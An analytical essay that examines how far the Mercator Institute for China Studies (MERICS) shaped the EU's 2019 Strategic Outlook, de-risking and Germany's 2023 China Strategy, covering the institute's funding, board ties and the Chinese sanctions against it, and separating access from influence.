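# How MERICS has influenced EU and German policy on China

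## What is MERICS, and what would count as influence?

The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) is a think tank in Berlin that studies contemporary China and advises European governments, parliaments and companies on how to deal with it. Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation, founded it in 2013 and still owns it. European policy on China has changed a good deal since then. In March 2019 the European Commission and the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs published the Strategic Outlook, which described China as a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival. The EU and Germany later took up de-risking, which means reducing dependence on China where it threatens security or supply, and in July 2023 the German government adopted its first China Strategy. MERICS advised policymakers throughout this period, but it is harder to establish whether its advice changed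 what they did, and doing so requires a careful definition of "influence".

### Owner, money and people

MERICS opened on 15 November 2013 in Klosterstrasse, in central Berlin. In *Getting China right* (2023), MERICS's press release for its tenth anniversary, Wolfgang Rohe said it was founded because Germany had no institution whose information on contemporary China was both academically sound and useful in practice. Rohe then chaired the executive board of Stiftung Mercator, which owns MERICS, so his account is not independent. Other German institutes already worked on Asia, including the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), which gets all its funding from the federal budget. But none of them was a think tank of MERICS's size that worked only on China, and MERICS now calls itself the largest institute of its kind in Europe.

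Stiftung Mercator, a family foundation, owns MERICS. The Schmidts, merchants and entrepreneurs from Duisburg, set up the foundation in 1996. It is based in Essen and has offices in Berlin, Istanbul and Beijing. It committed €33 million to MERICS for 2013 to 2023. It was the only funder until 2018, after which MERICS also had to find other money. By 2023 the foundation's share had fallen to 66 percent of a budget of about €3.5 million. For 2024, MERICS's *Transparency* page lists the share as 52.6 percent of €3.96 million. The foundation has promised another €12 million for 2024 to 2028.

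Much of the new money comes from governments. In 2024 the German Foreign Office began to pay MERICS €500,000 a year in institutional funding, which is not tied to a particular project. Stiftung Mercator (2024) called the grant a sign that the government wanted to secure the institute's long-term future. The Chancellery, the research and economics ministries, the European Commission and two British ministries also supported projects or publications that year. In addition, 56 member companies and public bodies paid a total of about €240,000 in 2024, some 6 percent of the budget, for privileged access to MERICS's expertise. An earlier version of the institute's website also listed the US State Department and the Federation of German Industries (BDI), the main lobby of large German manufacturers, as sponsors for 2023. MERICS states that it keeps sole editorial control and that no single member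 paid more than 0.5 percent of the budget.

MERICS is small by think-tank standards. Dr. Wassermann Audit's *Bestätigungsvermerk* (auditor's report) for 2025 shows an average of 38 staff and a deficit of €348,442, up from about €200,000 the year before. Sebastian Heilmann, a political scientist from Trier, directed the institute for its first five years. Frank Pieke took over in August 2018, and Mikko Huotari has led it since 2020, now with Ursula Noack in charge of finance. MERICS opened its Brussels office in 2019, the year the EU published its Strategic Outlook, so it probably had little or no permanent presence in the city while EU officials were drafting that paper.

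### How a think tank reaches a decision

The simplest way for MERICS to influence policy is to publish papers, which officials read themselves or, more often, in a colleague's summary. It can also do so through private briefings, events, and studies commissioned by a ministry or parliament. MERICS describes most of these activities in the Lobbyregister's *Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) gGmbH* (2026), its entry in the Bundestag's public register of lobbyists. Staff write to politicians directly, send newsletters and reports, and invite members of the Bundestag and the government to events as speakers or guests. They hold talks with the Chancellery and the ministries, carry out research for ministries, and occasionally write an expert opinion for a Bundestag hearing. The entry lists six people who do this work and a cost of between €40,001 and €50,000 in 2025. It lists no specific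 laws that MERICS is trying to change.

That zero fits the institute's stated rule against lobbying on particular legislation, and it also makes any effect difficult to trace. If a trade association wants a clause changed, researchers can compare its demand with the final text, but they have much less to compare when an institute offers "a realistic analysis" of China.

Advisory boards are another route, and MERICS's board has a well-documented tie to the Foreign Office. A board list that MERICS published with its 2023 figures included Petra Sigmund, then the ministry's Director General for Asia and the Pacific, whose department deals with China. She has since left the board. MERICS's *Governance* page now lists Frank Hartmann, who heads the same department, which suggests that the seat goes with the job. The lists that include Ann Mettler give her post as vice president for Europe at Breakthrough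 Energy, the climate and energy group linked to Bill Gates, so her seat did not put a serving EU official on the board. None of the lists gives joining dates, so they don't show whether either woman was on the board in March 2019.

The board formally advises MERICS's management on strategy, so a senior diplomat on it can tell the institute what the ministry would like to know, as well as take the institute's ideas back to the ministry. The funding also followed existing policy. According to the Lobbyregister, MERICS received its Foreign Office grant for 2025 (€470,000) in the framework of the 2023 China Strategy. When the institute and the ministry agree, it is therefore not obvious which persuaded the other.

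People can also carry ideas between think tanks and government when they change jobs. This is common in Washington, where each new administration hires from think tanks and its officials later return to them. It is much less common in Germany. In their 2020 study of the country's foreign-policy think tanks, *Research and advice in foreign and security policy*, Christoph Bertram and Christiane Hoffmann found that a growing number of think-tank staff spend some time in a ministry, but that hardly any officials go the other way, partly because they doubt it would help their careers. MERICS's documented personal ties to government are through its board, not through analysts who became officials.

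### What policymakers said they lacked

The same study is the best general evidence on what German policymakers want from institutes like MERICS. But both foundations that commissioned it have an interest in MERICS, since Stiftung Mercator owns the institute and the Robert Bosch Stiftung also funds it. The researchers mapped 24 institutes, including MERICS, and conducted 50 confidential interviews between December 2019 and May 2020. Of these, 18 were with think-tank staff and only 16 with people in government or parliament, so the findings about what policymakers want rest on a fairly small group.

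That group did not doubt the quality of the research but complained that they could seldom use it. They said papers were too long and too academic, recommendations were vague, and many papers arrived too late for a minister to act on them. One respondent found it off-putting to open a document and see 24 pages. Others said the papers gave no sense of how to get a good idea past its opponents. Bertram and Hoffmann added that the institutes were too similar and too fond of consensus, and they listed China's development among the subjects that deserved more strategic attention.

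The study's sharpest criticism is of the large traditional institutes, and it largely spares some of the newer ones. MERICS, a specialist body founded in 2013, seems to belong with the newer ones, though the study does not grade it by name. Readers may reasonably take the study's funding into account when weighing these findings.

Bertram and Hoffmann's explanation of their method is the most useful passage for judging MERICS. They measured demand, meaning who gets invited, read and followed, because they reasoned that advice nobody uses cannot have an effect. But they said explicitly that demand does not establish that advice changed an opinion or a decision. Their interviews support this. One member of parliament doubted ever having completely changed position because of a think tank, but said that a conversation had certainly moved things along. A decision-maker said that relationships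 and direct contact matter more than any particular product. One think-tank employee thought that the political system would not suffer if every think tank in Berlin closed tomorrow.

### Four tests

Two things need separate names here. *Access* is contact with policymakers, through briefings, hearings, events, commissioned studies or board seats. *Influence* is a change in what policymakers believed, wrote or decided that would not have happened without the think tank. MERICS plainly has access. A claim that it had influence on a given policy has to face four questions:

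1. Did the work come first? A paper that appears after officials have settled their text cannot have shaped it, although its author may have briefed them earlier.
2. Did it reach the people who decided? These are often a handful of officials who hold the pen, and not the minister who signs.
3. Does its content reappear in the policy? An odd category, a particular figure or an unusual set of measures counts for more than a general mood.
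4. Would the policy have come anyway, in the same form and at about the same time?

The last question restates the definition of influence, and nobody can observe the answer directly. The other three can rule claims out. A claim about a policy text is doubtful if it fails on timing, readership or content. If it passes on all three, it is still only plausible, because several other advisers may have been telling the same officials the same thing.

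A shared phrase does not by itself show influence. If a MERICS paper calls China a competitor and a government paper does the same a year later, the government's drafters may still not have read the MERICS paper. The word may have come from a third source in both cases, or the drafters may have chosen it independently, since almost anyone would use "competitor" for a country that had begun to outsell their own.

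When a minister speaks at a MERICS event, the institute has reached an important policymaker. But the minister may have come to announce a policy that was already finished, and the speech alone does not show what, if anything, the minister learned from MERICS.

Answering the fourth question requires examining other possible causes: what business lobbies, other institutes and other governments were asking for, and how Beijing's own actions were changing European minds. Testimony from an official who helped draft the policy would be better evidence, though officials have their own reasons to be generous to an adviser or to remember an adviser's idea as theirs. An institute may also bring a policy forward by some months, or sharpen its wording, without having caused it.

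Missing evidence does not prove that MERICS lacked influence either. In *What do policymakers want from think tanks?*, MERICS analyst Pongratz reports the view of Alexander Graf Lambsdorff, then a member of the Bundestag, that think-tank work has most impact when nobody can easily trace where the idea came from. This view is also convenient for think tanks, because no record could refute it.

### The Chinese sanctions

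People who think MERICS is powerful can point to the Chinese government's sanctions against it. On 22 March 2021 EU ministers approved human-rights sanctions on eleven people and four entities in six countries, as the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council, 22 March 2021* (2021) records. Four of the people were officials in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs on a large scale. The same day, the Chinese Foreign Ministry (2021) announced sanctions on ten individuals and four entities that it accused of harming China's sovereignty and spreading "lies and disinformation". Eight of the individuals were members of the European or national parliaments and two were scholars. The entities were MERICS, a Danish foundation, a human-rights subcommittee of the European Parliament and the committee of ambassadors that handles EU security policy. The ministry barred the individuals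 and their families from China, Hong Kong and Macao, and restricted business with anyone associated with them. Times Higher Education's *China steps up targeting of European academics* (2021) took the entry ban to cover MERICS's scholars too.

MERICS (2021) rejected the allegations and said it would continue its fact-based analysis. Many China scholars were surprised to see it on the list. Steve Tsang, director of the China Institute at SOAS in London, told Quartz that nobody could fairly call MERICS hostile to China, and guessed that it was listed because of its reports on sensitive subjects. He also thought much of the listing was gesture politics, since Beijing could always refuse a researcher a visa without announcing anything. Thorsten Benner, director of the Global Public Policy Institute (GPPi) in Berlin, saw the list as an attempt to frighten other scholars, and said that a European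 conference had already withdrawn its invitation to one of the people on it. Benner's institute had written a report with MERICS on China's ambitions in Europe, so he was not a neutral observer.

Before the 2021 listing, the *Global Times*, a tabloid that belongs to the Communist Party's official newspaper, had accused that report of promoting confrontation between Chinese and European political models. The China Media Project noted that by the time of that accusation, the tabloid had been attacking MERICS for about a year and had even taken credit for a supposed fall in the institute's "negative" coverage. Cui Hongjian, of a think tank under China's foreign ministry, told the *Global Times* (2021) that the listing widened the target from the main critics on Xinjiang to people who had challenged China on human rights over many years, and that it was a warning to the EU to stop interfering.

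Beijing eased the sanctions slowly, with its timing tied to diplomacy. An unofficial Chinese delegation to Europe later met MERICS and reportedly discussed easing them, but the visit coincided with an EU agreement to extend its own measures, according to Lo's *China's olive branch to sanctioned German think tank 'poorly timed'*. In April 2025 Beijing lifted the sanctions on sitting members of the European Parliament. MERICS was still under restrictions on 1 May, according to Table.Media's *Why the EU remains cautious despite partial lifting of Chinese sanctions* (2025). In mid-July, a week before an EU–China summit, Beijing lifted the sanctions on Reinhard Bütikofer, a former member who had led the parliament's China delegation, according to Fakti's *China lifts sanctions against German politician* (2025). That month Beijing also eased the measures against MERICS at least in part, and Huotari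 was able to travel to China.

It is fair to conclude from this that Beijing regarded MERICS as unfriendly and prominent enough to make an example of. But this is weak evidence that MERICS influenced European policy. Chinese officials had no special knowledge of what policy drafters in Brussels and Berlin were reading. They punished MERICS in response to EU sanctions and relented when they wanted better relations with Europe, so the timing doesn't show how much its advice counted. A government may also punish an institute for what it publishes, or to scare others, without believing that any ministry follows its advice.

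The sanctions also make MERICS's influence harder to identify after 2021, because they affected European policy themselves. Bütikofer told Quartz that the European Parliament was very unlikely even to take up the investment agreement the EU had just negotiated with China while the sanctions remained in force. Some of the later hardening towards China may therefore be a reaction to Beijing's sanctions on MERICS and others rather than to what MERICS wrote.

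## Did MERICS help to produce the EU's 2019 description of China?

MERICS probably contributed to the climate of opinion in which EU officials wrote the Strategic Outlook, but there is no good evidence that it shaped the paper itself. It had published on several of the same subjects well before March 2019, so it could have influenced the text. But a few officials wrote the paper quickly among themselves, and it lacks the most distinctive parts of MERICS's work. Chinese takeovers and complaints from European companies also explain much of the change in attitudes, independently of MERICS.

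### The text and its drafters

The European Commission published *EU-China: A Strategic Outlook* on 12 March 2019. It describes China as a cooperation partner with closely aligned aims, a negotiating partner with which the EU must seek compromises, an economic competitor in the race to lead in technology, and "a systemic rival promoting alternative models of governance". Most summaries merge the two kinds of partner and so give three labels instead of four. The Strategic Outlook says China is all of these at once "in different policy areas", so it can be a partner on climate change and a competitor in high technology.

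Most of the rest of the paper proposes ten actions for the EU. These include a common approach to the security of 5G mobile networks, a law to help European firms win public contracts in China, and a search for gaps in EU law on foreign subsidies. The last action concerns investment screening, in which governments review foreign takeovers and can block or restrict them on security grounds.

Noah Barkin, a Berlin journalist and fellow at the German Marshall Fund (GMF), a transatlantic think tank, gives the most detailed account of the drafting. Barkin (2020) writes in *Watching China in Europe* that the paper was the work of Martin Selmayr, the top adviser to Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker, together with Helga Schmid and Gunnar Wiegand of the European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service. An official told him that they went through the text line by line, asking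 whether they could make it "a bit stronger, a bit clearer". The page for GMF's *Watching China in Europe* podcast also calls Selmayr the driving force, but Barkin hosts the podcast, so this is not independent confirmation.

Earl Wang, a doctoral researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, interviewed EU officials in 2021 and gives a compatible account. His *EU's Paradigm Shift Towards the Rise of China* (2022) quotes a study by three European policy institutes, which found that senior officials from the Commission, the EEAS and some member states kept the draft "in close hold". They worked from ideas supplied by the EEAS's strategic planners and from the EU's joint intelligence analysis. The planners may well have read MERICS papers, and Wang's interviewees include unnamed outside experts who had contributed to EU foreign policy, but neither Barkin nor Wang mentions MERICS in describing the drafting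 or otherwise connects it to the text.

The footnotes don't show that MERICS contributed either, since they cite no think tanks. This is only weak evidence against a contribution, because official papers tend to cite other official papers.

The role of national leaders is less certain. Brattberg and Le Corre (2020), in *The EU and China in 2020*, wrote that Juncker drove the process together with Angela Merkel and Emmanuel Macron. But a German official told Barkin that the term "systemic rival" "did not come from us", and other officials said Merkel had complained that it was beginning to define the relationship. MERICS's best-documented ties are to ministries in Berlin, so if the German government did not supply the term, it is less likely to have come from MERICS through those ties. All three drafters Barkin names were German, but that does not show whether they had read MERICS's work.

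Sources also disagree about when the leaders endorsed the paper. The EEAS announced that they would discuss and endorse the ten actions at their summit on 21 March 2019. Brattberg and Le Corre wrote that the leaders quickly did so, but Barkin reports broad support behind closed doors and no formal endorsement. Poggetti (2021) writes that all 27 leaders formally backed the paper at a special summit on 1 and 2 October 2020, and Wang gives the same date.

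### What MERICS had published

In May 2015 the Chinese government issued "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan covering ten sectors, including robotics, aerospace and new materials. In December 2016 MERICS published a study of the plan by Jost Wübbeke and colleagues, who argued that China wanted to replace foreign technology with its own and then help its companies win markets abroad. The Strategic Outlook similarly said that the plan aimed to build domestic champions and turn them into global leaders.

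They could have reached that view by other routes, though. The European Union Chamber of Commerce in China published its own report in March 2017, criticising the plan in the subtitle for putting industrial policy ahead of market forces. The plan itself was also public. The Commission's drafters cited the Chinese State Council directly, whereas Su (2025), in *From a Partner for Cooperation to a Systemic Rival for De-risking*, takes the list of ten sectors from the MERICS study.

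MERICS also compiled yearly figures on Chinese investment in Europe with Rhodium Group, an American research firm. *Don't Make a Rival Out of the Dragon* (Morozowski, 2020) charts them alongside Eurostat data. Chinese direct investment in the EU rose from €6.7 billion in 2013 to €37.2 billion in 2016, then fell to €17.3 billion in 2018. European investment in China stayed between €6.9 billion and €10.5 billion a year. MERICS and Rhodium presented this as a growing imbalance and called for more reciprocity.

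The MERICS investment figures measure yearly flows, which make China look like a larger investor than the total stock does. According to *Narrating the China Threat* (Tsimonis and Rogelja 2020), Chinese investors held only 0.9 percent of the foreign-owned investment stock in the EU, and European holdings in China were 2.6 times as large as Chinese holdings in Europe. The Strategic Outlook gives several figures for trade but none for Chinese investment in Europe, so the best-known MERICS numbers do not appear in it.

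*Authoritarian Advance*, which MERICS published with GPPi in February 2018, dealt more with politics than economics. It argued that China was using investment, media, universities and friendly elites to gain political influence in Europe, and that China was also exporting its model of government, or at least trying to make it popular. Tsimonis and Rogelja note that the European Parliament's research service devoted a briefing to the report. This is the clearest official use of any of the three publications. But the Parliament had no known part in writing the Strategic Outlook, which the Commission addressed to it and other bodies.

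*Authoritarian Advance* is also the MERICS publication that comes closest to the Strategic Outlook's phrase about a rival "promoting alternative models of governance", but the two documents have little else in common. Much of *Authoritarian Advance* deals with Confucius Institutes, Chinese student associations, paid newspaper supplements and networks of think tanks. The Strategic Outlook mentions none of these and refers only in passing to "information operations". *Authoritarian Advance* also says that "all areas of interaction with China are potentially problematic", whereas the Commission sorted the relationship by policy area and kept some areas for partnership. Judged by content, then, the case for MERICS's influence rests on one general idea and few specific points.

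### Takeovers, business and Washington

German attitudes began to change with two Chinese takeover bids. In May 2016 the Chinese appliance maker Midea offered about $5 billion for Kuka, a German manufacturer of industrial robots. The bid caught the government off guard, according to Barkin's *Germany's Strategic Gray Zone With China* (2020). Ministers had no obvious legal way to stop it, and no European company would outbid Midea. Months later the Obama administration forced Germany to withdraw its approval for the Chinese takeover of Aixtron, a German supplier to the chip industry whose technology was used to upgrade Patriot missile systems. Senior German officials later acknowledged that 2016 was a wake-up moment.

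The MERICS study of "Made in China 2025" came out that December. It may have helped officials understand the takeovers by connecting them to an industrial plan, but it cannot have been what first alarmed them. Su thinks the Kuka deal itself settled the European debate about the plan in favour of the sceptics.

Barkin and Su both trace investment screening to the takeovers. Germany tightened its own rules, and in 2017 it joined France and Italy in asking the Commission to look into an EU-wide system. Juncker proposed one that September, saying "we are not naive free traders". EU institutions had settled the main points by November 2018, so the Strategic Outlook only had to urge member states to put the new regulation into practice. MERICS's investment figures may also have strengthened the case for screening, since ministers could quote the record figure for 2016.

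Businesses were also growing frustrated with China. German companies had long discouraged their politicians from complaining about China because they were making so much money there. According to Barkin, they changed their minds when Chinese competitors improved faster than expected and conditions in China became more difficult. In a paper for GIGA (2019), a research institute in Hamburg, Fraser Cameron wrote that the main reason for the EU's shift was business frustration at China's broken promises to open its economy, with American pressure in the background.

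The effect of American pressure is harder to judge. Su finds that Donald Trump's tariffs and his attacks on China made little impression in Europe at first, because Europeans saw them as part of his general hostility to trade. The American campaign against the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, which Washington stepped up in early 2019, had more effect, and the Strategic Outlook includes a separate action on 5G security. Poggetti, who co-wrote *Authoritarian Advance*, also credits the United States with starting debates on subjects such as 5G, but she says that European governments' interest in their own sovereignty and security drove their decisions, and she does not claim credit for think tanks.

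Public opinion probably explains less than one might expect. Su says that favourable views of China fell rapidly in 2018, but the polling figures in the same article show little movement in Germany, where 53 percent of people had an unfavourable view in 2017, 54 percent in 2018 and 56 percent in 2019. The share rose to 71 percent in 2020, after the Strategic Outlook. The earlier change in attitudes seems to have happened mainly among officials, politicians and business leaders, who are also most likely to read a think tank's reports.

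### "Systemic competitor" and "systemic rival"

The earliest traceable use of "systemic competitor" in this debate is in a 25-page draft by the BDI, the German industry lobby. Reuters had seen the draft, and Barkin gave its title as "Partner and Systemic Competitor" in *German firms urged to cut dependence on China*, which the Qatari newspaper The Peninsula carried on 31 October 2018. The BDI published the final version on 10 January 2019, with 54 demands for Berlin and Brussels, according to its announcement, *Strengthen the European Union to better compete with China*. Two months later the Commission had its own paper, which Brattberg and Le Corre thought reflected the BDI's mood.

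The BDI is therefore a better candidate than MERICS for the source of the wording. It used a nearly identical phrase, combined it with "partner", and addressed its demands to the Commission. But similar wording does not prove influence by a business lobby any more than by a think tank, and the two phrases differ slightly in meaning. BDI's *Partner and Systemic Competitor* (2019) describes competition between a liberal market economy and a state-dominated one. The Commission gave economic competition a separate label and reserved "systemic rival" for models of governance.

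Others were already using "systemic" in that political sense. In December 2017 the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), another think tank, published a report describing China and the EU as heading "towards a systemic clash". In February 2018, the same month *Authoritarian Advance* was published, the German foreign minister Sigmar Gabriel warned that China was developing a "comprehensive systemic alternative to the Western model". Gabriel had dealt with the Kuka and Aixtron bids as economy minister, so he had his own reasons for concern. In 2017 he had also called on China to follow a "one Europe" policy, and Poggetti of MERICS responded that September with an article about his remarks.

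MERICS could still have influenced the wording through the BDI, which was one of MERICS's sponsors by 2023. Someone at the institute may also have used the phrase before October 2018. Showing influence in either case would require testimony from the people who wrote the BDI paper or the Strategic Outlook.

MERICS published its two main reports after the Kuka bid but before the BDI's paper:

| Date | Event |
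| --- | --- |
| May 2016 | Midea bids for Kuka |
| December 2016 | MERICS publishes its study of "Made in China 2025" |
| 2017 | Germany, France and Italy ask for EU investment screening |
| September 2017 | Juncker proposes a screening system |
| December 2017 | ECFR writes of a "systemic clash" |
| February 2018 | MERICS and GPPi publish *Authoritarian Advance*; Gabriel speaks of a "systemic alternative" |
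| October 2018 | Reuters reports on the BDI's draft |
| January 2019 | The BDI publishes its paper |
| March 2019 | The Commission and the High Representative publish the Strategic Outlook |

### What academic studies add

Konstantinos Tsimonis and Igor Rogelja make the strongest case that think tanks such as MERICS affected the European debate, and they think the effect was harmful. They accuse the institutes of securitisation, which in political science means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies exceptional measures.

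Tsimonis and Rogelja looked for policy-relevant work among 200 think-tank reports that the European Parliament's research service had circulated to members, 136 of them in 2017 and 2018. They kept 69 reports by European institutes on China's economic presence in Europe, then narrowed these to the 33 that recommended policies. They found that 20 of the 33 treated Chinese business as an actual or potential threat.

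The critics object that such reports treat Chinese companies as arms of the state and ignore their commercial motives. For example, the shipping company COSCO gained control of the Greek port of Piraeus through two international tenders, and Greece had promised the second sale under its bailout agreement with the EU. The critics also complain that think tanks mistake ordinary disagreement among EU members for Chinese success in dividing them. Their harshest criticism is of *Authoritarian Advance*, which they say treats China as dangerous because of its political system, regardless of what China does. Some of this criticism is persuasive. The report's warnings about Chinese student associations, for instance, relied heavily on incidents in America and Australia. But the report also cautioned against a campaign targeting Chinese citizens, as the critics acknowledge.

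Tsimonis and Rogelja argue that analysts and politicians who were already inclined to worry about China began to describe it in the same language, and that each side made the other's view seem more reasonable. In their account, think tanks supplied specialist analysis that helped politicians settle on what they wanted, and the shared language then made measures such as investment screening easier to justify. Tsimonis and Rogelja do not say that think tanks persuaded Merkel, Macron or Juncker.

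This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. Tsimonis and Rogelja deliberately chose reports that built a threat narrative, and they say their sample is not meant to be representative. The study shows that the Parliament's researchers circulated such reports and that politicians said similar things, but not who read the reports or whether any politician would have spoken differently without them. The timing also raises doubts, because Merkel reportedly called German industrialists naive about Chinese investment in August 2016, and Macron and Juncker made their own remarks about naivety in 2017, all before *Authoritarian Advance* was published.

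Poggetti's 2021 paper emphasises governments' own interests, which amounts to a different explanation, though it is not a reply to this criticism. Tsimonis and Rogelja asked authors at ECFR, one of the institutes they criticised, for the source of a claim that Japanese ships had had difficulty docking at Piraeus. They report that they never received an answer.

A later journal article, *Bundling threats*, also gives ideas a role. Mikael Mattlin of the Finnish Institute of International Affairs and his co-author Breslin attribute Europe's negative turn on China to four underlying reasons, three precipitating ones, and the active spread of a particular academic and policy narrative. They think this narrative lumps together risks that analysts should keep apart. An institute like MERICS could have helped to spread it, but the article is about how Europeans came to see China, so it doesn't show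 who influenced the EU's 2019 description.

Shaun Breslin also supervised a doctoral thesis at Warwick that is more sceptical about think tanks. *Germany's Contemporary Relations with China* (Hilgers, 2021) examines how Germany made its China policy from 1998 to 2017. Its interviewees describe MERICS staff as regular participants and experts on call, which is good evidence of access. But Hilgers concludes that think tanks had no direct strategic influence.

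That answer deserves some weight because it comes from research on decision-making rather than on published texts. But it is limited as evidence about MERICS, which existed for only about the last four of the nineteen years studied. The thesis gives think tanks about two pages, and the period it covers ends before *Authoritarian Advance* and the Strategic Outlook. It also focuses on Berlin, whereas the Strategic Outlook was drafted in Brussels.

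Hilgers also remarks that think tanks followed the BDI's path. If this refers to the BDI's January 2019 paper, it is wrong about MERICS, which had published its study of "Made in China 2025" two years earlier and *Authoritarian Advance* eleven months earlier. The BDI had held back its criticism for years because it feared Beijing would punish its members. The remark makes more sense if it refers to what companies were telling officials and analysts in private from about 2016. MERICS may have been publishing what German manufacturers were not yet willing to say in public.

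## What part did MERICS play in de-risking and Germany's 2023 China Strategy?

MERICS hosted events at which de-risking and Germany's China Strategy were presented, and the German government praised it by name in the strategy. This is good evidence that MERICS had access to policymakers, but there is much weaker evidence that it influenced either policy. Germany's governing parties had already agreed in 2021 to reduce strategic dependence on China. Chancellor Olaf Scholz appears to have used the word "de-risking" before the head of the European Commission did, and MERICS's own director said that key impetus for China policy had come from Brussels.

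### Von der Leyen's speech

On 30 March 2023, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke in Brussels at an event that MERICS held with the European Policy Centre (EPC), a think tank based there. According to the Commission's transcript, *Speech by President von der Leyen on EU-China relations* (2023), she argued that China was becoming more repressive at home and more assertive abroad, and that its leaders wanted the world to depend more on China and China to depend less on the world. She said that decoupling, or broadly cutting economic ties, was neither viable nor in Europe's interest, and that Europe should "de-risk" instead.

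Her proposal had two strands. One was diplomatic: European leaders should keep talking to Beijing, raise their complaints openly, and cooperate where interests overlapped, for example on climate change and pandemics. The other was economic. Von der Leyen considered most trade with China harmless, so she wanted the EU to test where its dependence was most dangerous and then act in four ways:

1. Make European industry more competitive and resilient, above all in health, digital and clean technology. She said that the EU got 98 percent of its rare earths and 93 percent of its magnesium from China.
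2. Use existing trade instruments faster and more boldly, including investment screening, export controls and the rules on foreign subsidies.
3. Develop new defensive tools for sensitive technologies such as microchips and artificial intelligence. One possibility was a review of European investment abroad, in case it helped China's armed forces.
4. Work with other countries through trade agreements and infrastructure projects, so that Europe had more suppliers to choose from.

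Von der Leyen praised MERICS's "unique expertise" and expressed solidarity with it over the Chinese sanctions, but she cited none of its publications. That is only weak evidence against its influence, since politicians rarely cite sources in speeches. Her main evidence about Chinese intentions was Xi Jinping's own words, which she quoted several times. She also said that some of Europe's partners were "more advanced in their thinking on de-risking", and she recalled what had happened to Japan's imports of Chinese rare earths during a dispute a decade earlier.

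Von der Leyen also had a reason to speak at MERICS that was unrelated to its ideas. The Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, observed that the location was "part of the messaging" because MERICS had been under Chinese sanctions for two years. By speaking there, she could show that Beijing had failed to isolate MERICS.

Von der Leyen spoke to a MERICS audience again on 16 November 2023, at a Berlin conference the institute organised with the think tank ECFR. In *Speech by Ursula von der Leyen at the European China Conference 2023* (2023), she regrouped de-risking under the headings of defending Europe's economic interests, dialogue, and diversification. She called MERICS one of the most authoritative sources of expertise on China, and said ECFR had "not only analysed but shaped" European foreign policy. These were courtesies to her hosts, so the difference between the two descriptions may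 mean nothing. She also said the EU institutions were hiring more China experts of their own.

### Where de-risking came from

De-risking was originally a finance term. GPPi's *Time to Get Serious with "De-Risking"* (2024) credits Scholz with using it a few months before von der Leyen. *De-Risking*, a post on a personal blog (mhoefert, 2023), quotes him calling in late 2022 for more resilience and more varied trade relations, or "de-risking, to put it this way". A blog is a weak source for a quotation, but Huotari, MERICS's director, gave the same order of events. In a July 2023 interview in Braun's newsletter issue *China strategy*, he said that the concept had "worked its way from a chancellor's speech to the White House". He did not hint there that anyone at MERICS had suggested the word to Scholz, though it would have been a natural moment to do so.

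The term "de-risking" spread quickly after von der Leyen's March speech. The Atlantic Council's *Ursula von der Leyen set Europe's 'de-risking' in motion* notes that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, endorsed her approach in April 2023 and that G7 leaders adopted the term in May. It adds that the Commission had proposed two of the main laws now associated with de-risking, on clean-technology manufacturing and critical raw materials, before the speech. They were partly a response to American subsidies.

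MERICS has a stronger claim to the idea of de-risking than to the term itself. In October 2022, five months before von der Leyen's speech, it held a conference with ECFR in Berlin for policymakers and experts from across Europe. MERICS's *2022 European Caucus on China* (2022) records that the opening panel discussed Europe's dependencies on China and the lessons of its relationship with Russia. This is essentially the argument for de-risking, and the conference came early enough to have influenced von der Leyen.

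But governments had already accepted much of that argument. The 2021 coalition agreement called for work with like-minded countries to reduce strategic dependencies on China, and G7 leaders promised coordinated action on dependencies at their June 2022 summit in Elmau. The BDI, the German industry federation, had already urged companies to rely less on the Chinese market in a 2018 draft. MERICS's 2016 study of "Made in China 2025" dealt with a related but different danger, that Chinese firms would replace their foreign competitors. MERICS may have helped officials work out which dependencies mattered, but it did not have to persuade them that dependence was a problem.

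### Writing the China Strategy

The Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, who formed a government under Scholz in December 2021, had agreed that Germany needed a comprehensive China strategy within the EU's common policy. The clearest sign that officials wanted MERICS's help came on 26 January 2022, when Tobias Lindner, a minister of state at the Foreign Office, told a MERICS audience that its advice and that of others would be "in even higher demand" while the government prepared the strategy. He also promised to consult companies, campaign groups, foreign partners and think tanks working on China (Lindner 2022, *Keynote speech by Minister of State Tobias Lindner*).

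The outcome of that invitation is unclear. The opposition Christian Democrats later asked the government whom it had consulted and when they had met. In November 2022 the government replied only that it regularly talked to states and municipalities, researchers, business and civil society (German Federal Government, *Stand der China-Strategie der Bundesregierung*, 2022). It named nobody and declined to give details of an internal process that was still under way. When the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, presented the finished strategy, she spoke of "countless discussions" with ministries, members of parliament, companies, academics, campaign groups and other governments. She thanked MERICS for hosting her and called it one of Europe's leading research institutes, but did not mention any contribution to the strategy's text (Baerbock, *Speech by Foreign Minister Baerbock at MERICS*, 2023).

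Wolfgang Röhr, a retired German diplomat who later worked at Tongji University in Shanghai, doubts that the government consulted as widely as Lindner had promised. In *The East Asia Concept of the German Federal Foreign Office (2002)* (Röhr, 2024), he cites a Christian Democrat who complained in the Bundestag that parliament, the federal states, business and European partners had not taken part. MERICS quite likely still briefed the government privately, given Lindner's invitation and the institute's ties to the Foreign Office. But no public record shows that its staff saw, commented on or changed an official draft.

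The Foreign Office led the work on the strategy, but every ministry and the Chancellery took part, and people in other ministries certainly changed the drafts. *Germany's new China strategy* (Bartsch and Wessling, 2023) gives MERICS's account of the dispute over timing. The Foreign Office, under the Green politician Baerbock, wanted to finish early in 2023, well before German and Chinese ministers met in June. The Chancellery, under the Social Democrat Scholz, delayed the strategy until after that meeting.

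The same division appeared over Hamburg's port, where the Chinese state shipping company COSCO wanted to buy a stake. The economics ministry, also under a Green minister, and six other ministries warned against it. The Chancellery nevertheless helped push through a smaller stake, and the parties completed the deal the day before the June talks began. The Chancellery was the office that most needed persuading, whatever MERICS was telling the Foreign Office.

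### What the government adopted

The cabinet adopted the strategy on 13 July 2023, and Baerbock presented it the same day at MERICS, which Beijing had imposed sanctions on. Huotari then moderated a discussion with two members of the Bundestag and a business lawyer. Röhr found the choice of venue remarkable, since the Foreign Office is only a few hundred metres away. Baerbock presented the strategy alone, whereas Scholz and four ministers had presented the National Security Strategy together at the federal press conference a month earlier.

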